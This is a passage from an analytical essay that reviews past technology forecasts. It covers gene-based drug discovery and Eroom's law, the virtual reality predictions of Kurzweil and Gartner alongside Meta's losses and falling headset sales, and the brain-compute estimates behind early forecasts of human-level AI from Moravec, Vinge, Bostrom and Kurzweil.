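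So the slowest necessary step was finding out which biological process to interfere with and proving in patients that doing so helped. A genome sequence lists the candidates. For type 2 diabetes, Collins and his co-authors expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, each raising the risk slightly. They were right about the slight effects, but geneticists have since linked hundreds of places in the genome to the disease. A chemist can't tell from such a long list which protein to block.

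Scannell blames much of the decline on the laboratory tests and animal experiments that companies use to choose drugs for human trials. He argues that their accuracy matters far more than the number of drugs a company can put through them. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and a laboratory test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 100 bad ones will pass along with the one that works, so fewer than 1% of the drugs that reach human trials will succeed. Testing ten times as many candidates leaves that percentage unchanged, but cutting the share of bad ones that pass to 1% would raise it to about 8%.

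According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), the number of drugs in development rose about fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. Yearly approvals grew more slowly, roughly doubling.

Scannell also argues that a new medicine has to beat older ones that have become cheap. When a drug's patent expires, the price often drops to about a tenth, and the drug works as well as before. These cheap drugs now make up more than 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Animal tests for high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies found good drugs early, and nearly all antidepressants were on sale by the early 1990s. Companies therefore had little to gain from making new drugs for high blood pressure and depression, two of the conditions for which Collins and his colleagues expected gene-based drugs by 2020.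 The research money moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory tests are poor.

People can misuse Eroom's law as easily as any other trend. Richard Jones, the physicist who criticised Drexler's plans, extended the trend in *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, on Soft Machines, and found that by 2329 a single new drug would cost more than the output of the world economy. He called the extrapolation "ludicrous", though he thought the problem was real. The decline in drug research productivity had already stopped around 2010.

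Genetics is part of the reason for that. When one faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients, reproduce the fault in an animal and test drugs with some confidence. Companies have therefore turned to rare diseases. *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the annual review by the American drug regulator, the FDA, lists 46 new drugs for 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. About half of the 46 treat rare diseases. Cheap sequencing did help produce drugs after all, but each one treats few patients. Scannell calls the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall.

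### What biotechnology delivered

Counting approvals gives a minor cancer drug the same weight as a vaccine that billions of people receive, so the biggest successes should be considered separately.

Messenger RNA vaccines give cells temporary genetic instructions for making one harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Sequencing let Moderna design its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the large trials took most of the rest of the year. Sequencing a virus quickly does not guarantee a vaccine. Kurzweil cited the 31 days it took to sequence the SARS virus, compared with 15 years for HIV, as proof of acceleration. No company ever brought a SARS vaccine to market, partly because the epidemic ended before anyone could test one properly. By 2020 researchers had spent years on related viruses and knew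 which protein to copy, and governments were paying for the trials.

Gene editing owes more to the genome project. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first treatment to use the gene-cutting tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. Doctors remove blood-forming cells from the patient, disable a genetic switch in them and return them to the body. The cells then make the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth, which substitutes for the faulty adult form. Scientists had known the cause of the disease since the 1950s, but they found this switch around 2008, by comparing the genomes of people who keep making fetal haemoglobin as adults.

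In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby known as KJ the first gene-editing treatment made for a single patient. He had a rare and often fatal disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. Over about six months, researchers designed a treatment to correct one wrong letter in his DNA and packed it in fatty particles like those in the Covid-19 vaccines. He improved enough to go home that summer. This comes close to the treatment matched to a person's genes that Collins hoped for, though one case isn't enough to tell how often the method would work.

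The weight-loss drugs are the greatest commercial success, and they owe little to the human genome project. They imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps the body release insulin. Scientists discovered the hormone in the 1980s by studying the gene that encodes it, years before the project began. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, is still a product of biotechnology, since engineered yeast makes most of the molecule. The newest of these drugs, a daily pill called orforglipron, is a small molecule that factories can make by ordinary chemistry, without engineered yeast. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mid-Year Review* (2026) reports that the FDA approved it for weight loss in April 2026.

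By Deloitte's figures, the large companies' expected yearly return on late-stage research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the GLP-1 drugs, the 2025 figure would have been 2.9%. Deloitte's reviewer notes that every edition of the study had named some technology, such as genomics or personalised medicine, as the answer to low productivity, and that each had taken longer to help than the optimists expected.

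### A wrong bet or a slow one

The best cases show roughly how slow biotechnology is. French researchers linked the gene PCSK9 to inherited high cholesterol in 2003. Other scientists soon found that people born with a weakened copy had unusually low cholesterol and few heart attacks, which was strong evidence that blocking the gene's protein would be safe and useful. Regulators approved the first drugs to block it in 2015, 12 years after the discovery. Casgevy took about 15 years from the discovery of the genetic switch it targets.

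Collins and his colleagues left about the same interval in their forecasts. They expected researchers to begin finding genes for common diseases between 2006 and 2008, and drugs for many of those diseases to be arriving by 2020, 12 to 14 years later. That was enough time for a drug that succeeded at the first attempt. But with a 10% success rate, a company that put one drug into trials for each of ten diseases should have expected one approval. Collins could have worked out in 2001 that the date was wrong, because the failure rate of drug trials was already known.

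PCSK9 drugs also count against the idea that the whole approach was mistaken. They are gene-based treatments for high cholesterol, the condition that sent John to his doctor, and they reached the market five years after his imaginary appointment. Their sales were disappointing, much as one would expect from Scannell's argument. The drugs cost about $14,000 a year at first, and insurers resisted paying when older cholesterol pills cost very little.

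Biotechnology was a good choice, though its results came slowly. It has produced vaccines for billions of people, treatments for inherited diseases that had none and drugs that make obesity treatable, while nobody has yet built a molecular assembler. Forecasters mistakenly thought that reading the genome was the hard part, which was often true only for rare diseases with a single cause. For diabetes, depression and most heart disease, the sequence was an early step in a search that is still going on, and many of the genes involved may have effects too small to make them useful drug targets.

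## The case for virtual reality and what followed

By 2000 few forecasters still expected much from virtual reality. Joy, the National Intelligence Council and *Technology Review* all left it out of their lists, and many people who remembered the arcade headsets and the Virtual Boy thought its time had passed. Its remaining backers thought the idea was sound but the equipment had been released too early.

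### A replacement for the senses

Jaron Lanier, who founded VPL and popularized the term "virtual reality", cared most about what people could do in it together. VPL sold a system that put two people in the same computer-generated scene. In interviews around 1990, Lanier looked forward to "post-symbolic communication", in which people would make things in a shared world to show each other instead of describing them in words.

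The journalist Howard Rheingold toured the laboratories for his book *Virtual Reality* (1991). At Brooks's laboratory in North Carolina, he tried a motorised arm that let chemists feel a drug molecule push and pull against a protein. He also expected that in about 30 years people would wear light suits that let them touch each other at a distance, but such suits were not in common use by around 2020.

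Backers of virtual reality argued that people know a place, or another person, through signals that reach their senses. If a machine could supply the same signals, a meeting or a holiday would no longer require a journey. Virtual reality would then compete with offices, airlines and cinemas, so its backers expected much more from it than from a new games console.

Mark Pesce, who helped create a language for putting three-dimensional scenes on the web, made a gentler case in *The Playful World* (2000). He took three toys as early signs of larger changes: the Furby for artificial intelligence, Lego's programmable bricks for nanotechnology, and the PlayStation 2 for virtual reality. He argued that children who grew up with such toys would expect the world around them to respond to them. Like many forecasters of the time, Pesce hedged, and his prediction relied more on a generation's habits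 than on any one device.

### Images on the retina by 2009

The firm dates came from Kurzweil (2000), who expected in *Dear PC* that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would write images onto people's retinas and provide "full-immersion visual virtual reality". Going to a website would mean entering a virtual place and meeting other people there. He expected touch to take longer, but thought that by 2029 tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would replace the real signals from the eyes, ears and skin with artificial ones. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he had also forecast that by 2019 displays in glasses and contact lenses would be people's main way of dealing with computers and with each other.

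He reached these dates by extrapolating trends. Communication speeds were doubling every year, and technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, or about 175 times by volume. The shrinking trend held up very well for chips. The most advanced ones went from 180-nanometre technology in 2000 to 32-nanometre in 2010, a factor of 5.6.

But a headset is only partly made of chips. Its lenses have to cover the eye and its battery has to store enough energy, and neither shrinks as transistors do. The screens also need very high resolution. A person with good eyesight can make out about 60 pixels per degree of view, while Meta's Quest 3, released in 2023, shows about 25. Matching the eye over the same field of view would take nearly six times as many pixels.

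Kurzweil moved his date slightly later as it approached. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling the TED conference in 2005 that retinal images and full immersion would arrive by 2010. A year later, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that they would be "fairly routine" "early in the next decade".

After 2009, Kurzweil defended his forecast of eyeglass displays by saying that some did exist. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving*, he said he had never predicted that they would be the majority "or even common". That may be a fair reading of that forecast, but it doesn't justify his claim in 2000 that "we will be plugged in all the time", which was about ordinary life and not a few prototypes.

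The hardware has been arriving since, well behind schedule. Meta (2025) announced Ray-Ban glasses with a built-in display, controlled by a wristband that reads muscle signals. They show a small picture and do not replace the wearer's surroundings. The Meta VR Glasses, the closest thing to Kurzweil's immersive glasses, go on sale in spring 2027, 18 years after his date. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that they weigh about 100 grams and will cost $1,299.99. They are that light partly because the computer is in a separate box on a cable, and Kurzweil had expected the wires to be gone by 2009. Contact lenses with displays are further behind. Mojo Vision, the best-known company working on them, stopped development in 2023.

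### Eighty per cent of internet users

In April 2007 the research company Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users, and of the 500 largest American companies, would have a "second life" online by the end of 2011, according to The Media Leader's *80% Of Active Internet Users To Have Virtual Lives*. The phrase came from Second Life, an online world that people explored through a character on an ordinary screen, without a headset. Gartner did not mean that everyone would join Second Life itself. It told most companies to limit their spending until the technology settled down, according to iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*.

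Gartner's press release gave no method. In an August blog post, *Second Life is rubbish*, locock (2007) pointed out that nothing in the release justified the headline figure and wondered whether the analysts had guessed. Even so, Elon University quoted the figure as a study's estimate in the background to a survey of internet experts. Some people close to the industry found it believable because virtual worlds were growing so fast. Walk (2007), who had come up with the name Second Life, said in *Gartner Gets an Avatar* that the growth of children's worlds such as Club Penguin kept the forecast from being hyperbole.

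About 2.3 billion people were using the internet by the end of 2011, so Gartner's 80% would have been about 1.8 billion. The actual numbers were far smaller. A forecast by the research firm Strategy Analytics, which bnconcepts (2008) reposted, gave Second Life 12 million registered users and about one million active ones. Habbo Hotel, a much larger world for teenagers, had nearly 100 million registrations and 10 million visitors a month. Strategy Analytics was optimistic, and expected close to a billion registrations, with 27% of users active by 2017. That would still be only about 270 million active users, six years after Gartner's deadline.

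Even if any online identity counted as a second life, the forecast would still have failed, though by much less. Facebook had 845 million monthly users at the end of 2011. Steve Prentice, the Gartner analyst, had predicted that community would matter more than buying and selling in virtual worlds. People did want online communities, but they were happy with flat web pages, where they usually used their own names.

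In another forecast fifteen years later, Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people, about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse, a term for connected virtual worlds where people would work, shop and socialise. Roblox, a platform of user-made games played mainly on phones and computers, had around 150 million daily users in late 2025. Even if all of them counted as metaverse users, they would be less than a tenth of the number Gartner predicted.

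| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: 80% of active internet users with a virtual "second life" | 2011 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Kurzweil: glasses that write images on the retina | 2009 | Rare devices then, consumer glasses with small displays from 2025 |
| Kurzweil: websites as virtual places | 2009 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: displays in glasses and contact lenses as the main interface | 2019 | Missed, as phones kept that role |
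| Gartner: a quarter of people in the metaverse an hour a day | 2026 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Kurzweil: full immersion through robots in the brain | 2029 | Not yet due, and nobody has built such a robot |

### What Meta spent

Virtual reality's supporters can't say, as Drexler's could, that nobody had paid for a proper attempt at their technology. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion in 2014 and renamed itself Meta in 2021, after the metaverse it planned to build. According to Outlook Respawn's *Meta Retains Optimism in VR After Reality Labs Loses $83.6 Billion* (2026), the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses lost $83.6 billion over the six years to 2025.

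Meta (2026) reported that Reality Labs had an operating loss of $8.65 billion in the first half of this year, and Output Lag gives $4.13 billion for the third quarter. That brings the division's total losses to about $96 billion, roughly twice what the US government has put into its nanotechnology initiative since 2001. In those nine months the division lost about $10 for every dollar of its $1.28 billion in revenue.

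Much of this money did not go to virtual reality. UploadVR's *Meta Reality Labs revenue up as retailers stock Quest 3S* reports that in 2022 more than half of the division's spending went to research on augmented-reality glasses, which add images to the wearer's view of the real world. By early 2026 about 70% went to AI glasses and other wearable devices. But even if only a third of the losses came from virtual reality, that would be $32 billion, 16 times the price of Oculus.

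In January 2026 Meta eliminated about 1,500 jobs (a tenth of the division), closed three studios that made virtual reality games and ended Horizon Workrooms, its virtual meeting room, according to Outlook Respawn's *Meta Drops VR, Pivots Horizon Worlds to Mobile to Rival Roblox*. In February Meta's Samantha Ryan told developers that virtual reality had not grown as much or as quickly as the company had hoped, and that Horizon Worlds, the social world at the centre of the metaverse plan, would become almost entirely a phone product (Ryan, 2026, *Our Renewed Focus in 2026*).

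On 17 March Meta told users that Horizon Worlds would stop working on headsets in June, but it reversed the decision about a day later after they complained (Ahmad, 2026, *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash*). The users who objected were loyal but too few to change the company's direction. In October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company would release new virtual reality devices only after "major breakthroughs", and would put AI first. Eight months earlier, Ryan had promised developers a "robust roadmap" of headsets.

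### What people bought

Headset sales were highest during the pandemic, in 2021 and 2022. TechChannel News' *XR headwear shipments to dip 12% in 2026* reports a June forecast by the research firm Omdia that 4.7 million standalone headsets will ship in 2026 and fewer in 2027. XR, or extended reality, covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, and Omdia expected 6.2 million XR devices of all kinds to ship in 2026.

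That already looks too high. Omdia counted 1.9 million shipments in the first half, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. The second half would need to reach 4.3 million, compared with about 4 million in the same months of 2025. Valve's new Steam Frame headset may help. The first-half total includes light display glasses, whose share of shipments rose from 10% to 26%. Without them, shipments roughly halved.

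Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) and IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* define the market differently and report smaller declines. Smart glasses shipments grew, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026).

| Devices shipped | Period | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All XR headsets and display glasses | First half of 2026 | Down 38.7% | Telecompaper, from Omdia |
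| Virtual reality headsets | Second quarter of 2026 | Down 18% | Counterpoint Research |
| Mixed-reality headsets | Second quarter of 2026 | Down 22.3% | IDC |
| Smart glasses | Second quarter of 2026 | Up 35.3%, to 3.5 million | TechNode, from IDC |

Most smart glasses have a camera, speakers, a microphone and an AI assistant, but no display. In 2000, Kurzweil wrote that virtual assistants on devices without a screen would work entirely by conversation. His forecast of talking to computers is the part of his article that best matches what people are buying in 2026.

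### Capability and demand

Kurzweil was extrapolating what machines could do. Whether people would want the result was a separate question, and the trends in computing could not answer it. A person will use a headset for some task only if

V_headset − C > V_screen

where V_headset is what doing the task in a headset is worth to them, V_screen is what it is worth on the phone or computer they already have, and C is the extra cost, which includes the price, the weight on the face, any nausea and being cut off from the room. Faster chips and better displays raise the first value, but they raise the value of the screen as well. A headset in 2026 is far better than one in 2000, but it also has to compete with a far better phone.

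The pandemic tested the substitution argument very directly. In 2020 and 2021 hundreds of millions of people could not travel or go to the office, and headsets were affordable for the first time. People bought more headsets than ever, but for work and family gatherings they overwhelmingly used video calls on ordinary screens. Most evidently did not value the feeling of being in the same room enough to wear a headset.

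Virtual reality did well in uses that depend on replacing what the user senses. Gamers still buy headsets, though Neowin's *Bulky VR headsets face steep decline* reports that Quest shipments fell 42.3% in 2025, partly because of supply problems and partly because demand was weak beyond core gamers. Demand from companies and governments is holding up, according to Counterpoint Research, because they care less about price and can use the headsets to solve practical problems. The National Research Council described a similar professional market of pilots, surgeons and car designers in 1999, and that market has remained a niche.

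### Whether it is still early

Supporters such as UploadVR reply that headsets are far from mature and that much of what Meta records as a loss is long-term investment. Zuckerberg still believes that virtual reality is the first step towards everyday glasses that blend digital images with the real world, according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*. Some evidence supports this side. Ryan reported that spending on Meta's headset platform held steady in 2025, that purchases inside apps rose 13%, and that a games subscription had passed a million members. Steady spending while shipments fell suggests that existing owners kept using their headsets. This year's price rises, which Meta blamed on expensive memory chips, also mean that the latest sales figures understate underlying demand.

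But sales were falling for years before memory became expensive, and people have been calling the technology early for a long time. Brooks wrote in 1999 that virtual reality, which used to almost work, now "barely works", and he meant it as good news. Without a date, the claim that a technology is early fits any number of bad years, so it should come with figures that could count against it.

Annual VR headset shipments would have to rise for several years running and pass the 2021–22 peak without Meta selling at a loss. Surveys or company data would also have to show that most buyers still wear the headset every week a year after buying it, and that they spend a growing share of their time in it on something other than games. The rapid growth of smart glasses wouldn't count, because most of them aren't immersive.

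Supporters blame VR's poor sales partly on heavy headsets, and Meta's much lighter VR Glasses will be a good test of that explanation. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose about $15 billion in 2027. If it made $650 on each $1,300 pair after manufacturing costs, it would have to sell about 23 million a year to cover that loss, nearly five times the number of standalone headsets Omdia expected the whole industry to ship in 2026. Selling one or two million at full price in the first year, with owners still using them a year later, would fall far short of that, but it would be the best evidence in years that discomfort was the obstacle. If only people who already own a Quest buy them, weight was probably not what kept everyone else away.

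## The case for artificial intelligence

No machine had general intelligence in the 1990s, and those who bet on AI based their case on a calculation. Someone who knew how much computing a human brain does, and how fast computers were getting cheaper, could work out when a machine as powerful as a brain would be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this most thoroughly. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil published their own versions.

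### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and programmers had written robot vision software that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. To do the retina's job, a computer would therefore need:

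1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina, and he took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, a computer needs 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, to match the whole brain.

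The best supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec doubted that anyone would spend so much to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their brains cost about $1,000, so he needed the year in which a $1,000 computer would reach 100 million MIPS:

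year = starting year + T × log₂(target power ÷ starting power)

Here T is the time that computers take to double in power at a given price, and the logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they had to become a million times as powerful, which takes about 20 doublings. Moravec expected them to reach that level "before 2030".

Most of his arithmetic holds up:

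| Figure | Moravec's value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Computing done by the retina | 1,000 MIPS | Correct, given his inputs |
| Size of the brain relative to the retina | 100,000 times | His own dimensions for the retina give at least 30,000, and anatomists' measurements about 5,500 |
| Deep Blue's power at chess | 3 million MIPS | Correct: 200 million positions a second × 16,000 instructions each |
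| Computing done by one neuron | 1,000 instructions a second | Correct: 10¹⁴ ÷ 100 billion neurons |
| The brain's memory | 100 million megabytes | Correct if each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, which was a guess |
| Growth in computing power, 1960 to 1990 | 100,000-fold | Correct for the doubling times he gives |
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain | Before 2030 | 2017 if power doubles every year, 2027 if every 18 months, 2037 if every two years |

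Moravec got the retina's size wrong. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is roughly a quarter of a millimetre thick. Those measurements lower the estimate for the brain to about 5.5 million MIPS. This target is 18 times lower, but reaching it takes only about four fewer doublings of computing power, so the predicted date moves only four to six years earlier.

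Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue drew level with Garry Kasparov using about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction, and he would have found a different one just as plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power.

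The paper's first readers questioned Moravec's use of the retina more than his use of chess. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that it had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but complained that Moravec had not tried to answer the obvious objections. Anders Sandberg warned that the retina is a highly specialised, flat structure and might not represent the rest of the brain. He estimated that the brain was only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina if measured by number of neurons instead of volume. He also estimated the brain's computing power from the signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because one large neuron can do the work of several small ones, but accepted that his figure could be too high or too low.

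In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled guessing in the early 1970s that the brain did about a trillion operations a second. In the 1980s he raised this to 10 trillion, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he switched from counting neurons to measuring volume, which gave 100 trillion. He also lowered the computer's expected price to $1,000, but kept the date at about 2030 because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

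That date was for hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines with this much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, though he had also written of working towards "AI around 2020" in a reply to a reader of the 1998 paper.

### Three other forecasts

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He relied on the steady improvement of hardware and did not estimate the brain's power himself. He reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop accepted an earlier estimate by Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain. This put the date between 2002 and 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range.

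Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, and AI was only one of them. In the others, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought using computers to amplify human intelligence was probably much easier than building an artificial mind, so his forecast could have come true without AI.

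In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second on each connection. In 1997, $2,000 worth of chips designed for neural networks could do about two billion calculations a second. If that doubled every year, $2,000 would buy about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020, close to his estimate for the brain. He expected scientists to supply the software by scanning the brain and copying how it works, and machines to reach human-level intelligence about a decade after the hardware was ready.

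In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as the minimum a human-level machine would need. For the maximum, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. He wrote the result as 10¹⁷, although the product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and his dates fit the larger number. Starting from the best supercomputer of December 1997, he expected hardware to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines.

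Bostrom also gave the most explicit argument about software. He thought engineers could copy the brain if its abilities came mainly from a few simple learning rules rather than millions of inherited details. Animal experiments supported this. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks by correcting each connection according to its share of the error, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. He gave 2012 as the date for understanding the brain well enough to copy it, but called this "a wild guess".

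| Forecaster | Brain's power, in operations a second | Hardware ready | Human-level or greater intelligence | Source of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | No figure of his own | 2002 to 2032, from the 1992 workshop | 2005 to 2030 | Trial and error, or a route other than AI |
| Moravec (1998) | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for $1,000 | By 2050 | Gradual improvement of robots |
| Bostrom (1998) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004 to 2024, in the best supercomputers | By about 2033 | Learning rules copied from the brain |
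| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020, in a personal computer | About 2029 | Scans of the brain |

The four men relied on the same curve and shared much of their evidence, so their agreement counts for little more than one forecast. The curve also makes their disagreements about the brain less important, because even a large error changes the predicted date relatively little. Bostrom's highest figure for the brain is 2,500 times his lowest, but computers that double in power every year cover that gap in about 11 years.

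The curve doesn't predict how long the software will take, though, so each of them had to guess. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom wrote that he had set out "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, but that he gave it less than a 50% chance.

### A technology that speeds up the others

The argument that AI would matter more than biotechnology or nanotechnology does not depend on when AI arrives. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the reason in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need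 ever make", as long as people could keep it under control.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good and notes that Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In 1993 Vinge took up Good's argument and applied it to technology in general. He argued that machines smarter than people would make technology advance much faster, and would create still smarter machines in even less time.

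In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected superintelligence to bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields" because it would do the research itself. Six years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) stated the premise more plainly, writing that every invention has come from human thought and that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on the growth of civilisation. On this view, a machine that supplied thought cheaply would speed up all the other technologies. Better drugs or stronger materials would not speed up AI nearly as much.

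How much AI would speed up progress depends on how much of the work is thinking. Regulators approved the first PCSK9 drugs 12 years after researchers discovered the gene's role in high cholesterol. Suppose researchers spent four of those years deciding what to do and eight on laboratory work and trials. A machine that made every decision instantly would have cut the total only to eight years. It could help much more if it also chose drugs that failed less often, since failures account for most of the cost of drug development. But researchers would still have to wait for patients' results.

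The same question applies to AI's effect on AI, where Good's argument is in tension with Moravec's. Good's argument depends on a scarcity of clever designers limiting progress in building better machines, but Moravec thought AI researchers were short of computing power. If Moravec was right, a clever machine could speed up the development of its successors mainly by making computers faster or cheaper. He saw signs of this in the chip industry, where engineers were automating more and more of the design work and had cut the time between generations of computers from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. Vinge thought this might fail if chips became too complex for people to automate their design, because hardware progress would then level off before any machine was clever enough to help.

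Good argued, as Drexler did for the assembler, that if someone built the machine, everything else would follow quickly. When he added a date, he was no more accurate than Drexler. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

### Forty years of broken promises

Good's date and Herbert Simon's forecast for 1985 were part of a long run of failed predictions. In the 1950s governments had paid for a large project to translate Russian automatically, and by 1960 the results had disappointed almost everyone. Vinge mentioned a jibe by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for 30 years, and he gave calendar dates so that nobody could accuse him of always promising success 30 years ahead. A sceptic in 2000 could reasonably ask why the experts should be right this time, since they had been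 sure before.

Moravec replied that AI had never been fairly tested, because its researchers' computers had hardly improved even as computers in general improved rapidly. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this to shrinking budgets. AI laboratories used $10 million machines in the 1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. The price of computing power fell about as fast as the budgets, so researchers had roughly 1 MIPS throughout. On Moravec's scale, that was the power of an insect's brain, and Bostrom agreed that AI had achieved roughly insect-level intelligence at that time.

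After 1990 even small budgets bought more computing power every year, and AI programs reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country, and programs could read print and take dictation. Chess programs had run on powerful computers even before 1990, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. The number of moves these programs could examine rose about ten million-fold in forty years, and they went from hopeless play to beating the world champion.

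This explanation fits the failures well, but it came afterwards. Many of the people who made the early promises had thought their computers were good enough. Moravec recalled that his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing machines could support human-level AI and that the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Hanson found a more serious weakness in the reply. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they knew these needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, such as everyday common sense. Progress in chess was therefore evidence only about similar problems, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster hardware to help with problems that depended on knowledge.

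Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computing and knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but wrote that "under current circumstances" computing power determined the pace of progress. In his example of 1,000 researchers, firing all but ten and giving each of those ten a $10 million machine would bring sufficient hardware only six years sooner, and ten people could not make enough attempts to find what worked. By this reasoning, the price of computers fixed the earliest possible date for AI, and the number of people experimenting affected how soon after that date success would come.

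One reader, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million or more on a supercomputer for AI right away, since a machine slightly beyond human level could then improve itself. Moravec replied that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions and that too few people thought it would pay off. He preferred to wait for prices to fall. His forecast assumed that AI research would stay poorly funded until computers became cheap.

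Kurzweil defended the forecasts by pointing to his own record. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he claimed to have a method with "a set of mathematics behind it" that had let him foresee something like the World Wide Web and the fall of the Soviet Union. He had picked these examples himself, and success with computer networks was weak evidence about thinking machines. In *One Half of an Argument*, he made the fairer complaint that people stop calling something AI once it works, so the field loses credit for its successes while its failures still count against it.

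### Software that did not keep up

Programmers had a different reason for doubt. Joy, who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped to design three microprocessor families, said he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He wrote that "the software and hardware is so fragile", and computers so plainly could not think, that intelligent machines had always seemed very distant. After 20 years of trying, he still could not make computers as reliable as he wanted. The prospect of faster chips had made him take intelligent machines seriously, but it didn't change his view of software. He now expected the future to go worse than the enthusiasts imagined, partly because software was so fragile.

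In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier accepted that computers could become a million times as fast in about 30 years. But he argued that people would have to write the software that let computers design their own successors, and that they had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He called software's failure to improve along with hardware the "Great Shame of computer science" and described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which software becomes slower and more bloated until it uses up whatever the hardware provides.

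His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier the job had taken an hour. His new laptop was far faster and had to run all night. Lanier gave several reasons:

- **Larger problems can need disproportionately more work.** If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, 100 times as much data takes 10,000 times as much work. A computer that is 100 times as fast then needs 100 times as long.
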